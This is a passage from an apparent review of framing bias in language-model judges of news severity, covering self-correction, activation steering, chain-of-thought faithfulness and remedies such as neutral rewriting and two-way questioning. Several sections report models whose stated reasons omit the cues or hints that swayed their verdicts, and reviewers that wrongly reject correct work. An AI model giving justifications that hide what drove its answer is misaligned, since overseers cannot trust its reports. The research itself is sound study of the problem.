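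DeepSeek-R1 normally solved 96.4 percent of a set of school maths problems, and it solved 89.3 percent with a planted error. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4 to 43.1 percent, and the small Command R7B fell from 88.0 to 10.8 percent. The models other than R1 lost an average of 61.6 percentage points. So models can correct themselves without outside feedback, but only R1 did so reliably in these tests.

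The style of the text also seems to matter. QwQ, another reasoning model, solved 66.4 percent of the problems when the planted error was in its own partial solution, but only 24.0 percent when another model had written that partial solution. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ checks its work only when the text resembles its usual reasoning. If so, a judge reviewing a score alone might check less than one reviewing its own full analysis.

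Even R1's success may not carry over to framing. In one example, a problem stated that overtime paid 1.2 times the normal rate, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama corrected the rate to match the problem. A severity rating of 4.2 for the headline "Horror blaze rips through textile plant" can't be corrected in the same way, because nothing in the headline contradicts it.

### Reviewers that find faults in correct work

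Overcorrection also occurs when a model reviews someone else's work. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whether short programs met their written requirements. Each of the more than 700 tasks had one correct program and one faulty one, so the researchers could measure how often the models rejected correct programs as well as how often they accepted faulty ones.

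The models often rejected correct programs, and they did so more often when asked for explanations and fixes. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for a short explanation, and the most detailed asked the model to explain any fault and then fix the code.

The model gave its verdict before the explanation and did not revise it, so this was not a second look, and the explanation could not have changed the verdict. The instruction to explain and repair faults probably primed the model to find some, much as "find problems" did in the maths tests. A prompt that asks a judge to score an article, identify its own framing bias and supply a corrected score could affect the first score in a similar way.

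Jin and Chen propose a check that uses the model's suggested fix as evidence. If the model rejects a program, the check runs both the original and the repaired version through tests to see whether the repair was necessary. This gives the reviewer outside feedback, but no similar test exists for how severe a news event was.

### Does the model already know enough?

Supporters of reflection can reply that bias is different from faulty reasoning. A model that can't solve a maths problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, but one swayed by an alarming headline already has the knowledge that tone doesn't change the number of people injured, and may only need a reminder.

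Huang and colleagues don't rule out this argument. They note that models can often recognise an inappropriate response even when they can't find an error in their reasoning, and that reviews have made responses safer or changed their style. The gains that Yin and colleagues found with judge models also fit the argument.

A model can have the relevant knowledge and still fail to use it. GPT-3.5 answered many common-sense questions correctly, then changed those answers when it reviewed them. In Yin and colleagues' test, Claude identified the *Lancet* paper on autism as fraudulent but kept the answer that relied on it.

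A second look works best when the right answer follows from a simple rule. For example, if a question contains no evidence about which of two people behaved badly, the model should answer that nobody can tell. Scoring has no such rule, so a model that knows alarming words should not affect a severity rating still doesn't know whether to lower a 4.2 to 3.9 or to 3.3. If the words didn't affect the original score, any reduction would be an overcorrection.

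### Instructions that worsen a bias

General reminders to be objective have had very different effects on different biases. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that studied self-correction) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B on four families of bias, asking each question with and without an added instruction. For biases in judgement, the instruction told the model to think carefully, rely only on objective facts and expected outcomes, and consider all options fairly. The model received this instruction before it answered, so the study did not test a second look.

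| Family of bias | Measure | Change with instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement, such as anchoring | Accuracy | −4.4 |
| Information processing, such as the order of two answers | Accuracy | −1.1 |
| Social stereotypes | Accuracy | +5.9 |
| Response habits, such as choosing the first option | Independence from position | +40.5 |

The largest improvement is hard to interpret because, in the published example, the researchers told the model that the options were in random order and also changed the order. The original question asked whether living standards would get better, stay the same or get worse, and the second version moved "get better" from first place to last. A model that always expected improvement would go from always choosing the first option to never choosing it, without becoming less biased.

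The measure is also flawed because a model gets full marks for choosing the first option half the time, although many questions had more than two options. A model choosing at random would pick the first option 36.8 percent of the time and score only 0.74 out of 1.

The judgement family covers 30 biases, and its average accuracy combines very different results. Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model gave the same answer with and without the material meant to bias it.

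| Bias | Accuracy without instruction | Accuracy with instruction | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 17.7% | 24.3% | +6.6 |
| Halo effect (one good trait improves the rating of others) | 57.9% | 44.6% | −13.4 |
| Negativity bias (bad information counts for more than good) | 30.8% | 19.2% | −11.6 |
| Hyperbolic discounting (overvaluing immediate rewards) | 42.8% | 21.8% | −21.0 |

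The framing result is encouraging but weak. With about 100 pairs for each of the three models, a gain of 6.6 points is only about twice its standard error. It was also the third-largest gain among 30 biases, and the largest results in a long list tend to be partly luck. Even with the instruction, the models gave a different answer from their unbiased one in three-quarters of the framing cases.

The fall in accuracy on negativity bias is larger relative to its uncertainty, and it matters for scoring news, which often mixes good and bad information. An operator who added this instruction to reduce framing might make the scores depend more on bad news. But the accuracy measure is strict, because the models answered on an eleven-step scale and even a one-step difference counted as a failure. Lower accuracy therefore means that the answers agreed less often, but it doesn't show how far apart they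 were.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the instruction interfered with useful rules of thumb, especially in financial questions. Bini and colleagues found that a "rational investor" role helped slightly, but a long warning about human errors did harm. An instruction that works for one bias therefore needs a separate test on every other bias that matters for the task.

### Changing the model's internal activity

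Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce bias without relying on the model to follow an instruction. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If biased and unbiased processing produce points in different regions, the direction from one region to the other represents the bias.

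To find such directions, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that mentioned the same mental shortcut. One prompt encouraged the model to trust the shortcut and the other encouraged it to be doubtful. The direction is the difference between the average activations:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trust}} - \bar{h}_{\text{doubt}}$$

A simple classifier could tell from the activations which of the two prompts the model had read, with an average accuracy of 97.8 percent. This is weaker evidence of an internal bias than it sounds, because the researchers did not train the classifier on whether the model's answer was biased. It could have detected whether the prompt told the model to trust a shortcut or to doubt it. An earlier version of the experiment had a similar flaw, because only one prompt in each pair contained an instruction and the classifier learned to detect it.

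The researchers then subtracted the direction from the activations while the model was answering, a method called activation steering:

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. At the selected settings, the change reduced the share of biased responses by 26 to 32 percent in Llama and Qwen.

Huang and colleagues compared the learned directions with random ones for four families of bias in two models, and found that the random directions reduced bias about as well. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and the random directions did slightly better in three. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from disturbing the model's activity in general, rather than from removing a particular bias.

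Such a disturbance can also damage the model's other abilities. In a preliminary test with ten easy questions, such as the capital of France, accuracy fell from 100 to 6.7 percent at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at strengths of 1.0 and above. Llama's larger bias reductions required strengths of 1.6 to 3.0. The researchers report that Llama kept its abilities on 25 standard tests, but they ran those tests at a strength of 0.1, where bias fell by only 5 to 9 percentage points. Qwen lost an average of 19 points on the same tests when the researchers steered it against judgement biases at a strength of 2.2.

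## Can a model tell that a frame has moved its score?

A model usually can't tell that a frame has moved its score. Models' explanations often leave out the cues that changed their answers, and without special training, models are poor at predicting how they would have answered without a cue. A model can also state the relevant facts correctly while irrelevant material changes its choice.

### What a correction requires

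To correct a framed score, a judge has to notice that the frame influenced it, know the direction and size of the influence, and be able to adjust by that amount. The psychologists Wilson and Brekke described these conditions in 1994 in their work on "mental contamination", their term for unwanted judgements caused by mental processes a person is unaware of or can't control. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes their survey of experiments that warned people about a biasing influence. In some experiments awareness eliminated the bias, and in others people adjusted too little.

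A judge model that has read only one version of a text lacks the information to meet these conditions. Its score under frame A is

$$s_A = q + b_A$$

where $q$ is the score the facts deserve and $b_A$ is the push from the frame. If the model gives "Miner cuts 8 percent of its staff" a 4.2, the frame may have done nothing, or it may have lowered a deserved 4.9 by 0.7 points. Both fit the score equally well.

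Scoring the other headline shows only the difference between the two headlines' effects on the score. If "Miner keeps 92 percent of its staff" gets 5.6, then $b_B - b_A$ is 1.4 points, but the deserved score could be 4.2, 5.6 or something in between.

A model may have learned from its training text that alarming words make events seem worse, so it could infer which way those words shift its score. The size of the shift is harder to infer. It differed between models in Zhou and Zhang's headline test, so a correction that suited one model would be wrong for another.

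### Whether explanations name the cue

A model that noticed a cue's influence might mention it in its explanation. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these features changed the models' answers but did not appear in their chains of thought.

Young repeated this kind of test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

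| Hint | Answers that switched | Reasoning that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |

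The overall rate was 69.7 percent, and individual models ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was lowest for the hint about an earlier answer, which is the hint most like a second look.

Chance may explain part of that low rate. Models sometimes change an answer for no clear reason, and a few of those changes will match the hint by luck. Such cases would make up a larger share of 650 switches than of 3,232. The rate depends even more on how acknowledgement is defined. A different procedure, which first searched for telltale phrases, gave a rate of 97.3 percent for the professor hint and 68.6 percent for the earlier answer. The models apparently mentioned the professor nearly every time but often gave other reasons for the answer.

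Final answers mention the hint much less often than reasoning traces do. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the traces mentioned it, compared with 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0 percent and zero. An operator who stores only the verdict and a short justification would lose most of these mentions.

These hints were blunt, whereas a frame is usually part of the material. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested subtler cues on 15 open-weight models. Each prompt revealed a person's leaning, for example liberal or conservative, and asked a question such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The leaning appeared either in a plain summary or in raw material such as emails and browsing history. This text was either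 in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which is how a model receives files and search results.

Among answers that matched the leaning, the researchers counted how often the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, this was less common when the model had to infer the leaning from raw material, and also less common when the leaning came through a tool rather than a user message. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Misunderstanding the cues can't explain much of this, because the 11 models that took a separate reading test identified the leaning more than 80 percent of the time. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

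Each question had only two sides, so some of the matching answers were probably coincidences, with no influence to report. Still, a headline's wording is more like the raw emails than the summary, and a news-scoring system may well fetch its articles through a tool.

### Judges that explain their verdicts

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran the test on six judge models in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. Each model chose the better of two texts and gave a brief reason. The researchers attached an invented label to each text, then swapped the labels. One pair of labels dated the texts to 1950 and 2025, and another described the writers as educated and uneducated.

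The table gives the results for 100 pairs of short stories. The shift is how much more often, in percentage points, the judge chose the first story when it was labeled "2025" or "educated" than when it had the opposite label.

| Judge | Shift from date | Reasons naming the date | Shift from education | Reasons naming education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
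| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku's verdict depended on the date in at least 71 of the 100 pairs, yet none of its reasons mentioned a date. An earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (2025), also found that justifications never mentioned the labels that had shifted the verdicts.

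Mentioning a label did not prevent it from having an effect. On factual questions, Gemma mentioned the date in 46 percent of its reasons and Qwen in 57 percent, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. The date can be relevant to these questions, because a scientific explanation from 1950 may be outdated. Mentioning a label also does not prove that it had an effect. Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46 percent of its reasons on factual questions, but swapping the ethnicity labels moved its choices by only 3 points.

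The prompt format and the use of older models may both have contributed to the silence. The prompt asked for the verdict first and a short reason second, so the reason could only justify a choice the judge had already made. But longer reasoning does not guarantee a better account. GPT-5, for example, justified two contradictory verdicts on the same video game response.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. This is a fair point about the meaning of faithfulness, since a short account can omit one influence and describe others accurately, but it doesn't help an operator who needs to find the omitted influence.

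### Predicting the answer without the cue

A more direct test is to ask a model whether its answer would have been different without a particular cue. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this with two Qwen models in *Would this change your answer?* In one task, the model judged whether the writer of a Reddit post had behaved badly, after the user gave an opinion. In the other, it answered an exam question that came with a hint. The model then said whether removing the opinion or hint would change its answer. The researchers knew the correct reply because they had run the model ten times with the cue and ten times without it.

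The table shows how often each predictor said "yes, the answer would change". A perfect predictor would say yes in every case where the cue mattered and in no other. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts, serves as an outside observer.

| Predictor | Reddit, cue mattered | Reddit, cue did not matter | Exam, cue mattered | Exam, cue did not matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
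| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 on Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
| Opus 4.8 on Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Before training, the small model almost always answered that the cue had mattered, and the large one almost always answered that it hadn't. Neither could distinguish the Reddit cases where the cue mattered from those where it didn't. A researcher who tested only cases where the cue mattered would have wrongly concluded that the small model could almost always detect the cue's effect.

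The training consisted of tens of thousands of questions about how edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour, with answers from actual runs. It helped both models even though it didn't target these two tasks. But the models seem to have learned facts about behaviour rather than how to introspect. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about each other, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

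Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a closer link between behaviour and self-description. One of their datasets is close to a framing test because it presents the same moral story in the first or the third person and asks the model to judge the person in it. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its verdict depended on that framing, using its original behaviour as the answer key. The verdicts changed slightly during training. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 82 percent of the time. Explanations tracked the new behaviour only when the training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original.

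That result could hold even if models have no special view of their own workings, since a model's explanations can match its behaviour and still be no better than those of an equally well-trained outsider. The evidence is less encouraging for models without such training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier test in which models had to predict which of two equally applicable rules they would use, and did only slightly better than chance.

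### Getting the size right

Knowing that a cue mattered is still not enough to undo its effect. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 to make 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender, and also ran a blind version that mentioned neither. A model that can set this information aside should give the same answer as it does in the blind version.

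They measured each answer by its log-odds:

$$\text{response} = \ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

An increase of 1.34 would raise a 50 percent chance of "yes" to about 79 percent. The table shows the average distance from the blind answer.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
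| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version, shown later in the conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the target, and the instruction that asked for exactly the target answers moved them furthest. Many of these shifts may not have changed a decision, because even going from 99 to 99.99 percent adds 4.6 to the log-odds. The instructions somewhat reduced the average differences between groups, but they also changed individual answers in ways that hiding the group would not have. On a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 originally favoured men by 0.67. When asked to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender, it favoured women by 1.95.

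A test of disputes shows even more clearly that a model can misjudge how much to correct. GPT-4.1 read both sides of an argument and chose one. Labelling a side as the user's own raised its support for that side by an average of 9.34. When the prompt told it not to favour the user, the same label lowered its support by 5.94. The model adjusted in the right direction, but by about 15.3 when 9.3 would have cancelled the label's effect.

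Models have similar trouble with plain numbers. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), seven models predicted from a person's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000, then tried to flip their own prediction by revising those details. With no limit on the revision, 97 percent of the attempts succeeded. When the models had to make the smallest change that would work, only 36 percent succeeded, and most of the failures were changes too small to flip the prediction. The models could tell which direction to change the details but not by how much, even though age and education are much easier to measure than the tone of a headline.

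### Correct beliefs and a biased choice

An operator who checks whether a model has the facts right can still miss a frame's influence, as Zheng (2026) shows in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*. Eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, repeatedly chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that was either good or bad. A good stock paid $10 with 75 percent probability and lost $10 otherwise, and a bad stock had the opposite odds.

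Before each choice, the model viewed an image, such as one of a successful marriage proposal or a losing sports team, and described what the image brought to mind. According to the instructions, the image had nothing to do with the investment. After choosing, the model learned the stock's payoff and estimated the probability that the stock was good.

Switching from negative to positive images raised the share of stock choices by 16.8 percentage points. The stated probabilities barely changed and stayed close to the values that Bayes' rule gives.

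The payoffs make it possible to say when a choice is wrong. If $p$ is the probability that the stock is good, its expected payoff in dollars is

$$5p - 5(1-p) = 10p - 5$$

which exceeds the bond's $3 only when $p$ is above 0.8. Suppose the stock is equally likely to be good or bad at the start and then pays $10 once. Bayes' rule puts $p$ at 0.75, so a model that wants the highest expected payoff should take the bond. If a cheerful image tips it towards the stock, it can still report 75 percent, and an auditor who checks only the probability will find nothing wrong. Comparing the choice with the stated probability would reveal the error. Zheng found that the models would have earned significantly more by acting on their own estimates.

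A frame's effect on a severity score could go unnoticed in the same way. A judge might correctly report that a fire injured 48 people whichever headline it reads, yet rate the fire as more severe after reading the alarming one. Similarly, when Claude reviewed the fraudulent *Lancet* paper, it recognised the fraud but still found no bias in its verdict.

Belief and choice are less separate than the main result suggests. When Zheng asked for the probability immediately after the image task, the images changed both the model's estimate and its choice. In the usual order, the model gave its estimate only after it had chosen and seen a new payoff, so the estimate may differ from the one it would have given when choosing. The model's own description of the image also stayed in the conversation, and once Zheng accounted for how positive that description was, the image had no significant effect.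 The model's description may therefore explain most of the images' effect. The effect was weaker in the GPT-5 models.

Zheng also shifted a model's scores in a way that no one could detect by inspecting the scored text. GPT-4o-mini gave real stock headlines an average investment score of 0.20 after finetuning on invented positive financial news, and −0.41 after finetuning on invented negative news. The two versions disagreed more about ambiguous headlines than about those with precise numbers.

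### What people can and can't notice

People have similar difficulty setting aside what they know. Christian and Mazor cite research on hindsight bias, in which people who know a fact misjudge what they would have thought without it, even when they are told or given an incentive to overcome the bias.

Thinking more does not reliably make people less susceptible to framing. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave participants one of two versions of several decision problems, asked half of them to justify their choices, and measured how much each person enjoys thinking. Framing effects were substantial, and they were no smaller among people who were asked to justify their choices or who enjoyed thinking. Other experiments, however, have found no framing effect among people who both enjoy thinking and work through a problem in depth.

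*Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* reports that thoughtful people gave more consistent answers than others when they saw both versions of a problem. They could apply the principle that equivalent descriptions deserve the same choice once they saw that it was relevant. This fits Lim and colleagues' finding that supplying the opposite frame worked better than a second look alone.

The comparison with models doesn't extend to the mechanism, so the human experiments can't show how much reasoning helps a model. A model's written reasoning becomes part of the input for everything it writes next, so it can change the verdict for better or worse, while a person's written justification may come after the decision and leave it untouched. The human experiments also depend on memory, but tests of models don't have to. Someone who has read "Horror blaze rips through textile plant" can't erase it from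 memory before scoring the plain headline, but an operator can give the plain headline to the same model in a fresh run.

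## What reduces framing effects besides reflection?

The best-supported remedy is to change the model's input, by removing an irrelevant cue or adding facts missing from a headline. Combining several scores helps only if some are too high and others too low. Scoring a text again in a fresh run removes the influence of the earlier score but does not remove the frame.

### Removing cues and adding facts

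If a newspaper's name or the purpose of a score has no bearing on what the model is scoring, the operator can leave it out of the prompt. This requires no extra model calls, and the model doesn't have to estimate its own bias. Telling the model to ignore such information is a poor substitute. When Christian and Mazor told models to disregard a person's race and gender, the answers moved further from those the models gave without that information.

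A system that scores both truth and severity can score each in a separate call and include the newspaper's name only in the call that scores truth.

Supplying the article body removed 54 to 80 percent of the severity bias in Zhou and Zhang's headline test. This makes the input longer but requires no extra calls. It may help less if the article is as slanted as the headline, and the operator then has to change the text itself.

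### Neutral rewriting

Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, had models rewrite their own prompts and then answer the rewritten versions. Each model played an admissions officer for a programme that typically admits 30 percent of applicants. It read an invented student's profile and was asked whether it would admit the student or, in the other version, whether it would reject them. In the rewriting condition, the model reworded the prompt to keep cognitive bias from affecting a reviewer.

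The table shows the percentage of students GPT-4 admitted.

| Prompt | Asked whether to admit | Asked whether to reject | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.5% | 78.0% | 40.5 |
| With a warning about cognitive bias | 36.0% | 83.0% | 47.0 |
| With an example of consistent decisions | 42.5% | 83.5% | 41.0 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 27.0% | 28.0% | 1.0 |

A tendency to answer "no" would produce the original gap, because "no" rejects the student under one question and admits them under the other. Rewriting almost closed the gap, while the one-sentence warning widened it.

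A small gap does not show that the decisions were right. Averaging GPT-4's two original rates gives 58 percent, about twice the rate after rewriting. Averaging and rewriting would therefore admit very different numbers of students, though both would treat the two questions alike. The study has no correct decisions to compare the results with.

Rewriting worked less well for the other models. It changed GPT-3.5's gap from 16.5 points to 8.0 points in the opposite direction, while the warning left a gap of 3.5 points. Two small Llama 2 models admitted at most 6 percent of students with the original prompts and 31 to 46 percent after rewriting, so changes in their gaps mean little.

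### Rewriting compared with other prompts

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He et al., 2025) compares rewriting with three other prompts on seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. It tests social stereotypes rather than scoring. One test has 15,678 short questions, such as which of two officemates, a jogger or a wheelchair user, is the productive one. The other uses five-turn conversations and assesses the model's last reply.

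The other three were an advance warning, a second look, and a warning combined with a chain-of-thought instruction to think step by step about how to avoid bias.

The table gives the average percentage of answers that Xu and colleagues counted as free of bias, calculated from their results for each model. The last column shows how many tokens Llama 3.1 8B read and wrote for the short questions.

| Prompt | Short questions | Long conversations | Tokens (millions) |
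|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 53.7% | 71.4% | not reported |
| Advance warning | 62.8% | 92.3% | 1.2 |
| Second look | 79.0% | 90.5% | 1.6 |
| Neutral rewriting | 85.2% | 76.3% | 6.9 |
| Warning with chain of thought | 86.5% | 96.5% | 2.2 |

The warning with chain of thought worked best in both tests. Rewriting was a close second on short questions and the best prompt for two of the seven models, but it came last on long conversations. Xu and colleagues attribute this to long texts being hard to rewrite coherently. Some rewrites changed the meaning of the question, and 3.81 percent of the responses no longer addressed the original one. News articles are closer in length to the conversations than to the short questions, so rewriting may work poorly on them too.

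The scoring of the short questions also rewards overcorrection. As in Lim and colleagues' stereotype questions, the right response is always that nobody can tell, but an answer that goes against the stereotype gets equal credit. GPT-4o-mini originally gave stereotyped answers to 53.1 percent of the questions and opposite answers to 27.2 percent. After a second look, the figures were 20.8 and 35.7 percent, so the model now leaned against the stereotype, and the score counted this as an improvement. Rewriting left only 7.8 percent stereotyped and 4.4 percent opposite answers.

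Xu and colleagues also tried retraining. In one method, they finetuned a copy of the model to give biased answers, then subtracted the resulting change from the original model's parameters. This raised scores on the short questions for five of the six models tested, but lowered reading-test accuracy by 11 to 23 points in the four models they checked. Activation steering has a similar drawback.

### Rewriting news

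Rewriting an article is harder than rewriting a question, because the slant can be in the order of the facts and in what the writer emphasizes. The neutral rewrites in Liu's test reversed few of the edits that had created the slant, and identifying the frame first made little difference. Rewrites reversed 7.1 percent of the edits when the model correctly named both the type of slant and its direction, and 4.9 percent otherwise.

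*Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making* (2025) proposes having a model identify and analyse a bias before rewriting the prompt. The paper reports higher average accuracy on decision tasks than direct rewriting. Liu's models also made a diagnosis before rewriting each article, but most of the slant remained.

The rewrites scored 0.84 for preserving facts. This measure compares words and numbers and may penalise a faithful paraphrase, so the score doesn't mean that 16 percent of the facts were lost, but an operator should still check names and quantities after rewriting. False alarms are another risk. Among articles that Liu had not slanted, DeepSeek reported a framing problem in 17 percent, Qwen in 25 percent and Kimi in 75 percent.

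*UnBias-Plus* (2026) describes a tool that rewrites a text and lists each phrase it flags as biased, with an explanation and a suggested replacement. The list makes the changes easier to check, so an editor can reject a replacement that removes a fact.

### Asking the question both ways

For a yes-or-no verdict, the operator can ask whether a text has a property and, in a separate run, whether it lacks it. The system accepts the verdict if the two answers are consistent and sends the text for review if they aren't. A model can write the reversed question, as in Lim and colleagues' DeFrame procedure. If the scoring question is the same for every text, writing the reversed question takes one extra call in total.

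The same idea works for numerical scores. Suppose a model rates how severe an event is from 1 to 5, then in a fresh run rates how mild it is on the same scale. Let $q$ be the severity the facts deserve, $b$ the push from the text's wording and $c$ the model's habit of giving high numbers whatever the question. The two scores are

$$s_{\text{severe}} = q + b + c$$

$$s_{\text{mild}} = 6 - (q + b) + c$$

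Reversing the second score and averaging gives

$$\frac{s_{\text{severe}} + (6 - s_{\text{mild}})}{2} = q + b$$

If a fire deserves a 3, the headline adds 0.7, and the habit adds 0.2, then the model gives 3.9 for severity and 2.5 for mildness. The combined score is 3.7, because asking both ways removes the 0.2 from the habit but not the 0.7 from the headline.

The choice of scale can also matter. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate sentences on four numerical scales and converted the results to a range of 1 to 7. Changing the scale alone shifted a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of the shift came from a scale of −3 to 3, perhaps because judges treated its midpoint as "neutral" rather than as moderately toxic. More detailed prompts reduced the shift.

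### Averaging several versions

To cancel a shift caused by the text, the operator has to vary the text. If one version shifts the score by $b_1$ and another by $b_2$, their average is off by

$$\frac{b_1 + b_2}{2}$$

This is zero only if the shifts are equal and opposite. In Zhou and Zhang's test, emotional wording raised DeepSeek's severity ratings by 0.65 points and positive wording lowered them by 0.47. Averaging the two leaves

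$$\frac{0.65 - 0.47}{2} = +0.09$$

The same calculation leaves about 0.15 points for MiMo, 0.18 for Dots and 0.19 for LongCat. These shifts are much smaller than the original ones, but all four are positive because emotional wording had the stronger influence in every model. An error that is the same for every story would not change the stories' ranking, though it could push some over a threshold.

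The operator usually has one published headline and has to generate its opposite. An operator who already had the plain headline could score that instead. If the generated version is weaker than the original, averaging removes less of the original's shift. For example, if DeepSeek's positive version lowered the rating by only 0.15 points, the average would be 0.25 points too high.

### Using several models

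A panel of models can average out errors that differ from model to model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared model ratings with human ratings of 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. Three judges built on different models had an average bias 37 percent lower than a single judge's for sentiment and 35 percent lower for toxicity. When all three used the same prompt and scale, the reductions were 28 percent for sentiment and 19 percent for toxicity. Two judges also reduced bias, and adding more than three helped little more.

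The biases were small to begin with, at 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity, so a panel of three models reduced them by only a few hundredths of a point. The panel reduced bias because some models tended to rate too high and others too low.

Averaging scores across a panel of models may not cancel framing effects. All four of Zhou and Zhang's models rated events as more severe after reading the emotional headline, by an average of 0.75 points, so a panel of those models would have been about as susceptible as a typical member. A panel could still reduce other errors, but the operator would need to change the headline or supply the article to address the framing.

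### Rescoring in a fresh context

A fresh run without the earlier score avoids the anchoring that Kapetanovic and colleagues found. But a fresh run with the same headline and question should show the same framing effect as the first run, apart from random variation. To reduce that effect, the operator also needs to change something else, for example by replacing the headline with a neutral version.

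The evidence from reviews of other work is weaker. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 looked for 150 planted errors in 30 documents and other artifacts, and a second review did better in a fresh session than in the original session. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) later excluded one run whose origin was uncertain and found no significant difference between the fresh session (F1 of 28.6 percent) and the original session (27.1 percent).

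More rounds of review can make reviews worse. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, found that reviewers that asked follow-up questions and reviewed again caught somewhat more of the planted errors but raised 62 percent more false alarms. Song suggests that once a reviewer has found the real errors, it starts reporting false ones. Independent scores carry less of this risk, because an operator averages them instead of collecting every complaint.

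### Correcting scores with labelled examples

An operator can also estimate how much a cue raises the score and subtract that amount. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tests this for length, using texts about the Moon that contain known numbers of true and false statements. It used forty labelled examples, which cost $0.14, to decide whether to apply the correction. Even for a single batch of texts, a cheap judge with this check cost less than the $0.28 for a stronger judge.

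The researchers built those texts so that length had no connection to quality. In real news, wording and severity may be connected. If journalists use alarming words more often for worse events, a system that estimates the effect of those words by comparing different stories will count some of the real severity as bias. Comparing matched headlines about the same event avoids this problem. For DeepSeek, these comparisons suggest subtracting 0.65 points from the scores of emotional headlines, although that average will be wrong for many individual stories.

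### Human review

People can review the texts whose versions receive different scores, but the system that flags them has to allow for random variation. Suppose a model's scores for the same text have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the system flags any gap of at least 1 point between two versions. With one run per version, it would flag about 16 percent of texts that have no framing effect. Averaging five runs per version would reduce that to less than 1 percent.

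Reviewers should see both versions and the facts, because framing affects people too, and they tend to be more consistent when they see both descriptions. Their review will still miss texts that the model gives the same wrong score in both versions.

### What the remedies cost

The table gives the number of calls needed to process one text once.

| Method | Calls | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
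| Hide the source or purpose | 1 | Scores the text |
| Supply the article | 1 | Scores a longer text |
| Rewrite neutrally | 2 | Rewrites, then scores |
| Ask both ways | 2 | Scores under each question |
| Average two opposite versions | 3 | Writes one version, then scores both |
| Use three models | 3 | Scores once with each model |
| Second look, as in Yin and colleagues | 3 | Scores, analyses the score, then decides |

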